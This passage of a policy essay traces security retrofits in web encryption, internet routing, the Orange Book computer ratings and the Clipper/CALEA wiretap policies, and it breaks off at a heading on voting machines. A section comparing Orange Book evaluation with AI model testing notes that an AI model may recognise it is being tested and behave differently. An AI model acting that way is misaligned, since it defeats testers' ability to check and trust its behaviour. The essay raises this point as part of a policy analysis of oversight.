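2. A certificate authority, usually a company, checks that the owner controls the site's name. It then signs a certificate linking that name to the public key.
3. When someone visits, the site's server sends the certificate, and the browser checks the signature against a list of authorities that its maker has approved.
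4. The server proves that it holds the private key, and the two computers agree on a temporary key to encrypt the rest of the visit.

Any approved authority can issue a certificate for any site, and this is the system's weak point. In July 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, began issuing hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google. Attackers used the Google certificate to spy on the Gmail accounts of perhaps 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in that month but did not tell browser makers. The fraud became public in late August, when an Iranian user reported a warning from Chrome, which Google had programmed to accept only certain authorities for its own sites. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists, and the company went bankrupt within weeks. The Dutch government, one of its customers, had to replace its certificates.

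Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, published as a specification in 2013. An authority submits each certificate to public logs and receives a signed, dated receipt. The logs link their entries mathematically, so outsiders can detect whether one has been altered or deleted. Site owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. An intruder can still obtain a false certificate but cannot easily use it in secret, because since 2018 Chrome has rejected new certificates that lack log receipts.

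Certificates also used to cost money, and site owners often had to install and renew them by hand. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service whose founders included the browser maker Mozilla, began issuing free ones automatically in late 2015. Browser makers also pressed sites to use encryption. Chrome began labelling some unencrypted pages "Not secure" in 2017 and extended the label to all of them in July 2018.

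The share of Chrome page loads that used encryption rose from about 30–45 per cent in 2015 to 95–99 per cent around 2020, according to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025). It has barely moved since. Much of the remainder comes from private addresses inside homes and offices. Many home routers share the address 192.168.0.1, so it has no single owner for a certificate authority to verify. On Linux computers, 84 per cent of connections were encrypted, or nearly 97 per cent excluding private sites.

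As encryption spread, browser makers could enforce it more strictly. By October 2026 Chrome was asking all users for permission before opening an unencrypted public site. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that when much of the web was still unencrypted, any warning stronger than a label would have spoiled browsing. In a trial of the new prompt the year before, the typical user saw it less than once a week.

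Authorities still lose control of their keys, but browser makers now react faster. On 17 October 2026 a researcher reported that eight signing keys belonging to eMudhra, an Indian authority, were no longer secret. Firefox and Chrome blocked them that day, Apple on the 19th and Microsoft on the 20th, according to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026). Chrome users did not need to restart their browsers, according to Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026). Many other programs do not check for withdrawn certificates, so their users had to wait for software updates.

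The same companies can change the rules for the whole web. In December 2026 Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' ECDSA P-256 keys, a common type, as part of a faster move to quantum-resistant encryption. Visitors to sites that still depend on such a key will see a full-page warning. Owners of those sites have just over three months to get new certificates, and few governments could impose such a deadline on websites around the world.

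### Adding checks to routing

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. They exchange routing information through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), first published in 1989. Each network announces the blocks of addresses it can reach, and its neighbours pass the announcement on. In 1989 there were few networks and many of the operators knew one another, so BGP's designers included no way to check whether a network had any right to the addresses it announced.

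IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* (2026) recounts how Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan on 24 February 2008. YouTube was announcing a block of 1,024 addresses. Pakistan Telecom announced 256 of them as its own, and its provider in Hong Kong passed the announcement to the rest of the world. Routers follow the most specific route they have, so traffic for YouTube went to Pakistan, and much of the world could not reach the site for about two hours.

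The retrofit is the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), which the registries that hand out internet addresses began to offer widely in 2011. It works in four steps:

1. A registry certifies which organisation holds a block of addresses.
2. The holder signs a record naming the network that may announce the block, and the smallest piece of it that the network may announce separately.
3. Other operators download these records and compare them with the announcements they receive. An announcement that fits a record is valid, one that conflicts with the records is invalid, and one with no record is unknown.
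4. Operators who enforce the check discard invalid announcements. They still accept unknown ones, since otherwise they would lose contact with a large part of the internet.

If YouTube had signed such a record in 2008, Pakistan Telecom's announcement would have been invalid, and a provider that enforced the check would have stopped it in Hong Kong.

By October 2026 signed records covered 70 per cent of routes, up from 54 per cent a year earlier, according to IPinfo, a company that sells data about internet addresses. The actual protection is lower, because a signed record has no effect on a network whose operator ignores it.

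The check also covers only the network where a route is supposed to begin, so an attacker can still pretend to be a neighbour of that network and attract its traffic. A newer kind of signed record helps to expose this by listing the providers that carry a network's traffic to the wider internet. In *Seventy AS 0 ASPA objects, and the networks behind them*, Zhang (2026) counted only 4,136 networks that had published one by 16 November 2026. IPinfo reports that more than 52,000 networks have signed origin records.

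### Why browser makers could move faster

Web encryption also spread slowly at first. In 2015, after twenty years, it covered less than half of Chrome page loads, whereas signed route origins reached 70 per cent in about fifteen years. Encryption pulled ahead after 2015, once certificates were free and browser makers penalised sites without them.

Four companies, Google, Apple, Mozilla and Microsoft, make or supply the core software for nearly all the browsers people use. When they agree on a requirement, a site owner who ignores it loses visitors. Nobody has comparable power over network operators. An operator who signs a record gains little unless others check it, and checking mostly protects other people's addresses. An operator who checks may also discard a genuine route because an address holder's clerical error made it look invalid, and then have to deal with complaints from customers.

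Routing security improved faster when large organizations acted. Several of the biggest carriers began discarding invalid routes around 2020. IPinfo also credits regulators in Europe and, in North America, cloud companies and guidance from the Federal Communications Commission.

The legal scholars Mueller and Yoo argue in *Taking Standards Seriously* (2025) that voluntary standards have been the main way of governing digital technologies, and that markets, more than governments, have driven their adoption. This fits how engineers wrote the rules for web encryption and routing, but encryption became nearly universal only after a few companies made it hard to refuse.

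### The California report's lesson from the internet

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by California's governor, uses the internet as an example of why early design choices matter. According to the report, the internet's designers wrote its protocols for a small, trusted community, even though researchers were already warning about weak computer security in the 1970s. In 1988 a student's runaway program, the Morris worm, infected 5–10 per cent of connected machines within a day, but officials still dealt with incidents one at a time. By the time the internet was commercial, the flaws had "effectively become locked in". The report concludes that governments have a limited time to build safety into AI.

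Routing supports their argument best, although they do not discuss it. Operators are still adding a basic check to BGP 37 years after the protocol was published, because tens of thousands of them each have to adopt the check separately.

The Morris worm is weaker evidence. It spread through bugs in common programs, guessed passwords and settings that let users of one machine log in to another. Encrypting traffic would not have stopped it, and administrators could fix the faulty programs without touching TCP/IP. "Locked in" is also too strong for the web, where almost all traffic in Chrome had been encrypted for about five years when the report appeared. The delay left most web traffic readable for two decades, but nobody had to replace the network to encrypt it.

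Bommasani and colleagues give confusing estimates of the cost. They say the missed opportunity costs the United States "millions of dollars annually", then put consumers' losses at 0.9 to 4.1 per cent of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions of dollars or more. Neither figure separates losses caused by the early protocols from those caused by faulty software, stolen passwords and ordinary fraud.

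The designers of TCP/IP probably could not have built in much security. Public-key cryptography, on which certificates depend, first appeared in print in 1976, two years after Cerf and Kahn's design, and was slow on the computers of the time. The US government later began grading the security of individual computers, but had no secure network standard ready for general use, and its export controls discouraged strong encryption until the late 1990s. A more elaborate protocol might also have lost to a simpler rival, as OSI did.

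Building in security from the start was more realistic around 1990. Engineers designed BGP and the web more than a decade after public-key cryptography became known, when there were still few networks and websites to convert. The California report's lesson fits BGP and the web better than TCP/IP.

### The four questions

OSI's seven-layer model preceded mass networking, but TCP/IP had been running across ARPA's network for more than seven years when agencies had to start buying OSI products. Web encryption arrived when the web was young, but certificate logs and browser warnings came long after the web had spread. Signed route origins arrived when tens of thousands of networks were already exchanging routes.

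OSI's sponsors assumed that buyers would wait for a complete standard. Certificate authorities assume that each name has one owner, which is false inside homes and offices. Operators who check routes assume that the registries know who holds each address and that the holders keep their records accurate.

TCP/IP would probably have beaten OSI whatever rule the United States had adopted in 1988. Bradner notes that many other governments had requirements like GOSIP, and TCP/IP won in their countries too. It is much less certain that TCP/IP would have won without ARPA's money and its 1983 order. The official standard lost to a design that another part of the same government had backed earlier.

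Revising the mandate was easy. The government dropped it less than five years after it took effect, and most agencies had nothing to replace because few depended on OSI. The main losers were the computer companies and engineers who had spent years on the standard. Changing IP, the protocol that won, has been much harder. In 1992 several leaders of the internet's standards bodies suggested considering OSI protocols to overcome IP's limits on addressing and routing, and the assembled engineers removed them from office. The engineers defined their own replacement, IP version 6, in 1996, but by 2013 it carried about 1 per cent of internet traffic.

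## The Orange Book: grading computer security before networks and personal computers spread

In August 1983, a few months after the internet's forerunner switched to TCP/IP, the US Defense Department published a scale for grading the security of individual computers. It was titled the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria but known as the Orange Book, after the colour of its cover. The department reissued it with some revisions in December 1985 as a formal defence standard. Officials hoped manufacturers would compete for high grades, so that agencies could buy secure computers off the shelf.

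### One computer, many clearances

Military computers once ran one job at a time, so an agency could protect secret work by locking the room. In the 1960s, time-sharing let many people use one machine at once from separate terminals, so files with different levels of secrecy were in the same memory. The Air Force's Military Airlift Command, for example, wanted to handle occasional secret missions on a computer that people without clearance also used. No existing system could do this safely, and expert teams succeeded whenever they tried to break into one.

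In 1972 an Air Force panel estimated that the lack of secure shared computers cost the service $100 million a year. The panel proposed that each computer have a "reference monitor", a mechanism that checks every attempt to read or write data. The monitor must be protected from tampering by other programs and small enough for analysts to examine completely.

The government first paid contractors to build such systems. In the late 1970s Steve Walker, a Pentagon official, chose instead to have commercial manufacturers build secure products and a government centre grade them. The centre, later called the National Computer Security Center, opened in 1981 inside the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes. Lipner (2015) tells this history in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, partly from experience. He reviewed the criteria before publication and later managed a project to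 meet the highest grade.

### From D to A1

| Class | What it added |
|---|---|
| D | Nothing; for products that failed to reach a higher class |
| C1 | Logins and control over who may open a file, possibly only by group |
| C2 | Individual logins, a log of security-related events, and erasure of leftover data before another user gets the storage |
| B1 | Secrecy labels on files and users, with rules that users cannot override |
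| B2 | A formal model of the security rules, a modular design, a search for hidden leaks, and attempted break-ins |
| B3 | A security core small enough to analyse fully, and real-time alerts |
| A1 | The functions of B3, with mathematical methods to show that the design specification fits the model |

In the C classes, the owner of a file decides who may read it. From B1 upwards, the computer also enforces mandatory rules. A user cleared for secret material can read secret and confidential files but not top-secret ones, and a program working at the secret level cannot write to a confidential file. The write restriction guards against a Trojan horse, a program that does something useful while covertly copying secrets to a file that less trusted people can open.

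Even under these rules, programs can leak small amounts of information. A program with access to secrets could keep the processor busy until an agreed moment, and a second program could read the delay as a signal. Designers found they could slow these covert channels but not remove them all.

The criteria were written for a central computer shared by people with different clearances, where the main danger was disclosure. *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, a retrospective by Schaefer, one of the contributors to the criteria, confirms that the classes were explicitly for standalone computers. The centre's staff called B1 "training wheels" because they expected manufacturers to start there and move up as customers demanded more.

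### What an evaluation involved

Chokhani (1992) describes an evaluation in four phases:

1. Two or three evaluators visited the manufacturer, judged whether the basic design could reach the target class, and wrote a report of 20 to 40 pages.
2. While the manufacturer designed and built the product, three to five evaluators explained how they interpreted the criteria and reviewed its manuals, design documents and test plans.
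3. A team of five to eight studied the finished design, wrote an assessment of 100 to 200 pages and answered questions from a board of security experts.
4. The team ran the manufacturer's tests and some of its own. For B2 and above it also read the program code and tried to break in, and for A1 it checked the proofs. The board reviewed the results before the centre awarded a rating.

The centre paid for its own evaluators, but manufacturers spent far more on building and documenting the product. A rating covered one release of the software on particular hardware, so even a minor update could require another evaluation. From 1987 the centre let manufacturers keep a rating of B1 or lower if their own trained analysts checked each change.

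By 1990 the centre was completing about five evaluations a year, according to the National Academies' *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*. Many evaluators had little experience with complex systems, and a staff member told the Academies' committee, "We don't speed things up." Manufacturers typically took three to six years to develop and release a product. Evaluation tended to come late in that cycle, so products often received their ratings after newer ones had replaced them. Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military network, received its A1 rating in 1991 after five years of evaluation.

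Disagreements about wording added to the work. An early draft of the Orange Book listed IBM's RACF, a security add-on for mainframes, as a candidate for C2. In 1984 the centre gave it only C1, apparently because it did not erase leftover data, which IBM's engineers thought would slow the machine too much. The final version contained no such examples, so evaluators had to decide whether, say, a channel for messages between programs needed the same controls as a file. In 1988 one evaluator defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Evaluators demanded detailed design documents even for C2, and manufacturers hired people to write documents that their developers did not use.

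### Digital's cancelled A1 system

The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a leading computer manufacturer, conceived a high-security system for its VAX computers in 1981. Karger, Zurko and colleagues explain in *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture* that the system divided one VAX into several virtual machines. Each could run DEC's standard operating systems and applications, while a security kernel underneath controlled what data the virtual machines shared.

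According to MacKenzie and Pottinger's *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (1997), DEC had a working prototype in 1984 but did not begin full tests with outside users until late 1989. The tests went well, and the developers were confident of an A1 rating. But by then the VAX model the system ran on was slow and expensive compared with newer ones, and many customers had moved from shared computers to workstations. To save time, the developers had left out support for Ethernet, the common way to connect computers in a building. Export controls on B3 and A1 systems would also have hampered sales, even to NATO allies. Lipner, the manager responsible, cancelled the project in 1990 because he thought it would lose money, though some colleagues believed there were enough buyers.

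Honeywell got an A1 rating for its SCOMP system in the mid-1980s but sold fewer than 30 of the original version. When the company redesigned the system, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would add at most 5 per cent to the market available at B3. Honeywell stopped its formal proof work and aimed for B3.

MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle in which highly secure products took so long to build and evaluate that they were expensive and out of date. Most buyers chose cheaper, newer products, which left the few who remained to bear the development costs.

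### "C2 by '92"

The government then concentrated on a lower grade, C2. In 1987 NTISSC, a federal committee on information security, issued the *National Policy on Controlled Access Protection*, which gave agencies and their contractors five years to bring shared computers up to C2 if the users had different rights to classified or sensitive information. The policy became known by the slogan "C2 by '92".

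Like the OSI purchasing mandate, it allowed broad exceptions. An agency could exempt itself if stronger security would be prohibitively expensive, technically unsound or too slow to install. The National Academies' committee looked at 30 federal requests for bids from 1989 and found that 13 specified official security standards and five had no security requirement. The Air Force dropped a C2 requirement for personal computers because nobody sold one that met it.

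The policy nevertheless seems to have increased the supply of rated products. In Lipner's table, the centre never completed more than three evaluations a year before 1990, but it completed 17 in 1994 and 11 in 1995. Of the 76 evaluations it completed from 1984 to 1998, including repeats for new versions, 32 were at C2, 28 at B1 and only 15 at B2 or higher. Most manufacturers submitted their standard operating systems for C2, so an agency could satisfy the rule with a product it would probably have bought anyway.

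### A rating that did not cover the network

The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) found that the centre had not evaluated the network software of any computer it had rated. Adding that software formally voided the rating and put unexamined code into the part of the system that security depended on. The centre had published a supplement for networks, known as the Red Book, in 1987, but the Council judged that its rules for combining rated products had "not proven to be very useful".

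The gap remained as cheap commercial software spread. In the summer of 1996, Microsoft's Windows NT had a C2 rating only on machines with no network connection and with their floppy drives disabled. A government office could buy a rated product and lose the assurance the rating was supposed to provide by connecting it to a network.

Networks also made the mandatory rules harder to work under. In a Naval Research Laboratory experiment, an email system that followed them was almost unusable. Designers had to exempt some programs from the rules, which weakened the mathematical argument that the system was secure. Commercial customers had little use for the rules. A bank has no secret and top-secret clearances, and it worries more about someone altering an account than reading it. A manufacturer that added protection against unauthorised changes earned no extra credit under the Orange Book.

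### The Common Criteria

The centre evaluated only American companies' products, so European governments wrote their own criteria. The Orange Book tied each set of security functions to a fixed level of assurance, meaning confidence that the functions work. The Europeans graded the two separately, so a simple device could earn a high assurance grade without every function required in the higher American classes. American companies that sold in Europe now faced two evaluations.

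In 1999 an international agreement replaced both schemes with the Common Criteria, which mostly followed the European approach. Evaluators still demanded extensive design documents, and independent researchers began to find that evaluated products resisted attack no better than others. By 2005 some member countries doubted that the process worked. The members eventually replaced detailed examinations with tests for narrowly specified features. In 2014 officials running the American scheme concluded that broad evaluation of operating systems, the Orange Book's original purpose, was not worth its cost. The Common Criteria are still used in this narrower role, and the European Union based a certification scheme on them in 2024.

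### Too early, or too few buyers?

One partial explanation for the failure is that the Defense Department wrote the criteria too early. Nobody had sold mandatory controls to a broad commercial market, and the department specified security for shared computers, which were about to lose their dominance. This explains well why a C2 rating was weak on a networked machine, but not why the highest classes sold badly from the start. SCOMP earned its A1 rating while shared computers were still common, and agencies with classified files had the problem it addressed.

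Lipner puts more weight on demand, concluding that the government was too small a market to change how manufacturers built their products. The 1972 panel had assumed that the government would order secure computers and suppliers would deliver them, and it gave little thought to companies that had many other customers. By 1983 that assumption was out of date.

The high classes failed more because too few buyers were committed to them than because the government's share of the market shrank. Agencies that nominally required rated products often bought unrated ones. A small group of committed buyers might have kept one or two specialist manufacturers in business. Waiting until 1990 might have produced criteria that covered networks, but it would not have made agencies willing to pay for A1.

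### What survived

The Orange Book's C2 rating required individual logins, file permissions and audit logs, which are now standard. Lipner leaves open whether manufacturers would have added them without the Orange Book. They probably would have, since companies were already selling add-ons with these functions for IBM mainframes in the 1970s and early 1980s. But manufacturers may have built them into the operating system sooner because of the rating.

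Mandatory controls also came to serve a purpose that the authors had not planned for. By 2015 Google had made SELinux, which adds these controls to Linux, a standard part of Android, where it limits what each app and system program can do. Lipner still thought that year that SELinux was confined to specialised work. Billions of phones now enforce mandatory rules, mainly to contain faulty or malicious software rather than to separate secret files from top-secret ones.

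### The four questions

The centre was evaluating products before most people had a personal computer or a network connection, but Unix and IBM's main operating systems were already in use. Their age mattered because, as Chokhani explains, a manufacturer could add B1 features to an existing system, but B2 required designing for security from the beginning. IBM planned to bring its major systems up to B1 and was reluctant to go further.

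The Orange Book's criteria were written for standalone shared computers and customers who would pay for secrecy. Cheap personal computers and workstations would almost certainly have replaced shared machines whether or not the Orange Book existed. It did little to slow them because most buyers could ignore it.

Manufacturers suffered much of the harm from the mistaken assumptions. DEC, for example, spent nine years on a system it never sold. Lipner adds that researchers spent years on fruitless models of mandatory security. American officials took 31 years from the first edition to give up broad evaluations of operating systems, even though the Council had described the problem with networks in 1991.

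### The comparison with testing AI models

Developers and government institutes now test some AI models before release, and they face two of the Orange Book's difficulties. A test result applies to one version of a model, but developers keep changing their models. Customers also connect a model to tools, private files and other AI systems that the testers never saw, much as agencies connected rated computers to networks.

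The comparison is limited because AI testers can know less about what they examine than Orange Book evaluators could. Those evaluators could read a product's design and code and check them against a written list of features. No comparable document explains why an AI model behaves as it does, so testers rely mostly on observing it, often for days or weeks instead of years. An AI model may also recognise that it is being tested and act differently, which an operating system cannot do.

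The incentives also differ. Manufacturers could sell computers with a poor rating or none, so the scheme depended on buyers who cared about ratings. A developer can hold back an AI model that fails a test, and a government can make release conditional on passing. Such a rule would not depend on buyers, but an outdated test would then do more damage, because companies could not ignore it as most computer buyers ignored the Orange Book.

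## Government access to communications: the Clipper chip and the 1994 wiretap law

In 1993 and 1994 the US government made two attempts to keep telephone calls open to police wiretaps. The first was the Clipper chip, an encryption device. Like the Orange Book, it relied on voluntary purchases, and it had failed by 1996. The second was the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which is still in force and legally requires telephone companies to keep calls open to wiretaps.

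In both cases, officials wanted to inspect what people said over the network more than the network itself. But they had to have access built into the equipment before it was widely used, so they faced the same timing problem as regulators of reactors and computers.

### The case for built-in access and the case against

American police need a judge's order to tap a phone, and in 1994 judges authorised 1,154 taps, mostly in drug investigations. On the old network a technician could connect to the pair of wires that served a suspect's house. Digital switches, call forwarding and mobile phones made this harder, and encryption would make recorded calls unintelligible. The FBI argued that a court order is useless if nobody can carry it out, and said it wanted to keep a power Congress had granted in 1968.

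Some opponents replied that it would be safer to make wiretapping impossible than to trust officials to obey the law. Stewart Baker, the top lawyer at the National Security Agency (NSA), dismissed this view in a 1994 article quoted by MIT OpenCourseWare (2005), calling it "the long-delayed revenge of people who couldn't go to Woodstock" because they had maths homework.

Security researchers had a different objection, which holds even if every official is honest. A spy who steals the right password can use access built for the police without getting a warrant. Stored keys and wiretap controls are also unusually valuable to steal, and someone has to protect them for as long as the system runs. In 1997 eleven cryptographers and computer scientists warned that building a secure key-holding system on a national scale was far beyond their field's abilities.

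The police argue that lawful access is useful, while the researchers doubt that engineers can restrict it to lawful users. Both may be right, in which case a government has to weigh the crimes that wiretaps solve against the break-ins that the same access makes possible or more damaging.

### How Clipper divided a key

In 1992 AT&T announced a device, priced at about $1,200, that would encrypt calls on an ordinary telephone. The government persuaded the company to replace its original encryption with a chip designed by the NSA. In April 1993 the White House announced the chip, promising stronger encryption than many commercial products offered and continued access for police (White House, 1993).

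The arrangement was called key escrow, after the practice of leaving property with a third party until someone meets agreed conditions. It worked in five steps:

1. Officials gave each chip a serial number and its own secret key. They split the key into two parts and stored each part with a different agency. One part alone revealed nothing about the key.
2. When two people started a secure call, their devices agreed on a temporary key and used it to encrypt the conversation.
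3. Each chip also sent its serial number and a copy of the temporary key, which it had locked with its own secret key.
4. Police with a wiretap order recorded the call, read the serial number with a special decoder and asked both agencies for their parts.
5. The decoder combined the parts, unlocked the temporary key and decrypted the call.

In February 1994 Attorney General Janet Reno named NIST and the Treasury Department as the two key holders and published the procedures for releasing keys (Department of Justice, *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements*, 1994). Critics pointed out that both, like the FBI, belonged to the executive branch.

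The NSA kept Clipper's encryption method secret. NIST invited outside experts to examine it, and the experts' interim report of July 1993 supported the proposal, according to a chronology by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). Because the method was secret, manufacturers could supply Clipper only in tamper-resistant hardware, and software companies could not simply add it to their programs.

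### Buying a market for Clipper

In February 1994 the Commerce Department approved Clipper as a voluntary federal standard, which let agencies buy the chip for telephones and modems. The administration hoped these purchases would make the chip common and cheap enough for businesses to adopt it too. It also let manufacturers export Clipper products while still restricting exports of other strong encryption.

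The Justice Department ordered about 9,000 of AT&T's devices, using money confiscated from criminals. AT&T sold fewer than 20,000 Clipper devices in all, so the government was the main customer. The department's early order did not tip the market in the way that Arthur's model allows.

A secure telephone is useful only if the person at the other end has one too, and with 9,000 devices spread across federal offices, few businesses had anyone to call on one. Foreign customers had no reason to want a telephone whose keys the US government held. NIST received about 320 comments on the draft standard, of which only two were favourable. In a 1994 *Time*/CNN poll, 80 per cent of Americans opposed Clipper after pollsters described it to them. The same year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the escrow mechanism.

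In July 1994 Vice President Al Gore told Congress that the administration would consider alternatives to Clipper for computer networks. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had campaigned against Clipper, says the proposal ended in 1996. According to Vermeer, a National Academies report that year concluded that the advantages of wider use of encryption outweighed the disadvantages. Later proposals to have private companies hold the keys also failed.

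### A duty on telephone companies

Congress passed CALEA in October 1994. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which helps to implement the law, summarises its main requirements in the FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025). With a lawful order, a carrier must be able to:

- intercept a particular customer's communications;
- provide information that identifies calls, such as the numbers dialled, if it is reasonably available;
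- deliver both to the government;
- do all this unobtrusively, while protecting communications the order does not cover.

CALEA set a performance standard, whereas Clipper had specified a particular chip. Congress barred police from requiring or forbidding any specific design. Carriers did not have to decrypt what customers had encrypted themselves, and the law exempted email and other online services.

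The 1994 law set performance requirements instead of mandating a chip, so the long dispute that followed was over what performance was adequate. A carrier complies if it follows a published industry standard, although the FCC can rule the standard deficient. Engineers therefore had to work out how equipment would meet the law's four general duties. They published a standard in December 1997, but the FBI thought it left out functions that police needed, while privacy groups thought it gave the government too much access. The FCC added several of the FBI's requests in 1999, a federal court sent some of these back to the FCC the next year, and the FCC restored them in 2002.

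### How interception became part of the switch

Congress promised $500 million to help carriers modify equipment they had installed by 1 January 1995. By March 1998 carriers had not modified any of it and the FBI had not paid them any money, according to *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006), an audit by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General.

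The FBI then turned to the manufacturers. A modern telephone switch is a specialised computer, so its maker can add interception in software. The FBI agreed to buy licences for this software on behalf of the carriers that used the switches. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General reported that the first deal, for Nortel's software, was for $101.8 million. The FBI eventually spent about $450 million of the fund on these licences. A few deals with manufacturers could cover equipment all over the country, and carriers could use the software on both old and newer switches.

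Carriers still had to turn the software on. More than nine years after Congress acted, Justice Department auditors found that deployment was significantly delayed. In 2006 they reported that neither the FBI nor the FCC knew how many switches complied, because carriers did not have to report it. FBI staff said that police could not conduct proper surveillance on switches without active software, but the bureau could not show the auditors how much this had harmed investigations.

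By then calls were moving to the internet. In 2005 the FCC extended the duty to broadband companies and to internet telephone services that connect with the ordinary network, reasoning that they were replacing local telephone service. Vermeer recounts that the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, once refused a US government request to change its protocols to allow lawful access, saying this would harm security and privacy. Router manufacturers such as Cisco built interception functions into their equipment anyway, because their customers had to comply with the law.

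A Greek case showed that intruders could also use these functions. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used interception software in Vodafone Greece's Ericsson switches to tap about 100 mobile phones, including the prime minister's. Vodafone had not bought the option for lawful wiretaps, but the underlying software had arrived with a routine upgrade.

### What Salt Typhoon reached

In autumn 2024 American officials and journalists disclosed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into several US carriers. In November the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency confirmed that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied "certain information that was subject to U.S. law enforcement requests" made under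 court orders.

Investigators later found that the campaign dated back to at least 2019. By August 2025 the FBI had notified at least 600 organisations that the group was interested in their systems, and the known targets were in some 80 countries, according to Defense One's *Salt Typhoon hackers targeted over 80 countries, FBI says* (2025). The breached systems included those that several American carriers used to handle wiretap requests.

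It is less clear that built-in access let the hackers in. EPIC (2025) attributes the hack's success to the systems that CALEA required. But a senior FBI official quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) said these systems were not necessarily the way in. At two of the companies, the hackers had explored other parts of the network before moving to the wiretap systems. The FCC found the hackers had exploited publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses. Some of the flaws dated from 2018, and many carriers had never installed the available patches.

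Built-in access therefore seems to have increased what intruders could steal more than it increased their chances of getting in. That is still a serious harm, because a foreign intelligence service could learn from records of wiretap orders which of its agents the FBI is watching. Some of those records would exist without CALEA, since carriers have to keep track of court orders however they carry them out. CALEA also does not explain the theft of call records, which carriers keep for their own business.

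A federal review board might have determined how much the wiretap systems contributed to the Salt Typhoon intrusions. The Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2025) mentions press reports that the board would examine them, but the incoming Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

American telephone networks also have weaknesses unrelated to wiretapping. A report written for CISA in June 2022 called their condition "perilous", partly because of Signaling System 7, an old protocol that carriers use to set up calls between networks. CISA withheld the report for four years (Gallagher 2026, *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*). A former official told Gallagher that Salt Typhoon had used the protocol for early reconnaissance, though not to get into American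 networks.

Hackers also target the agencies that receive wiretap information. In February 2026 the FBI began investigating a breach of a network it uses to manage surveillance. The network held records of numbers that suspects had dialled and personal details of people under investigation. Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) reports that the intruders exploited the infrastructure of an internet provider's vendor. The notices to Congress did not identify the intruders.

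### The attempt to add a security duty

CALEA already required carriers to prevent unauthorised interception on their switching premises. In January 2025, days before the change of administration, the FCC ruled that this duty extended to securing their whole networks. Under the ruling, carriers that kept default passwords or failed to fix known flaws would probably be breaking the law.

Under new leadership, the FCC withdrew the January ruling in November by a vote of two to one. It now held that the duty covered only interception of live communications on switching premises, and that the FCC could not enforce its reading without first making rules. It also called the ruling vague and preferred the voluntary improvements carriers had promised, including faster repairs and tighter access controls. The carriers' trade associations welcomed the decision in USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC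 Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025).

The legal objections have some merit, since the statute mentions switching premises. But voluntary promises are a weak substitute, because many carriers had left known flaws unfixed for years. The government still requires carriers to maintain interception systems, but the FCC has no general rule requiring them to secure the surrounding networks.

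### Why CALEA outlasted Clipper

The main reason is that carriers had to comply with CALEA, whereas a business that disliked Clipper could buy another encryption product, use free software such as PGP, which had been available since 1991, or go without. There were also relatively few carriers, the FCC already regulated them, and they bought their switches from a handful of manufacturers, which the FBI could pay directly. Telephone customers never had to decide whether they wanted the wiretapping capability.

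CALEA was also easier to adapt. It required a result and left the method open, so the FCC could apply it to broadband eleven years later, when the equipment was very different. Clipper could only be used in hardware because its encryption algorithm was secret, and encryption was by then becoming an ordinary part of software.

Clipper was early, since hardly anyone encrypted telephone calls in 1993. CALEA, the 1994 wiretap law, came when digital switches were already widespread, so Congress had to pay for a retrofit. More than three years after the law passed, no carrier had modified any equipment. The law's extension to broadband was also a retrofit.

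Encryption without escrow would probably have become standard even if the White House had never proposed Clipper, because the methods were public and foreign companies could sell them. A law banning it might have slowed its spread. Digital switching would certainly have replaced the old equipment even without CALEA. Manufacturers would probably still have added interception functions, since many other countries require them, but American carriers might have installed them less uniformly.

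Clipper's sponsors assumed that callers would let the US government hold their encryption keys. When that proved wrong, the government lost a few million dollars on telephones, and most businesses had nothing to replace. CALEA was based on the assumption that a carrier could usually understand the conversations it carried. This was true of ordinary calls, but many people now use apps that encrypt messages on their phones, so a carrier can give police only the scrambled data. CALEA does not require carriers to undo this encryption or web encryption, which later became nearly universal.

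Taxpayers paid about $450 million for CALEA software, and carriers paid for much of the newer equipment. People whose calls or records the hackers stole were also harmed, though CALEA is only partly responsible. Repealing the law would not fully solve the problem, because police would still bring court orders and carriers would need a way to comply.

After Salt Typhoon, a CISA official advised Americans in December 2024 to protect themselves with encryption, and attached no conditions. The FBI recommended "responsibly managed" encryption, its term for encryption that the provider can still unlock for a court.

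## US voting machines: bought before the standards were ready

Congress passed the wiretap law when digital telephone switches were already in use, but it paid for the rapid purchase of new voting machines itself. The same law created the agency that would write the technical standards, and the machines arrived before the standards were ready. Many stored votes only in their own memory, and states have spent about twenty years replacing those machines.

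### The money and the deadline

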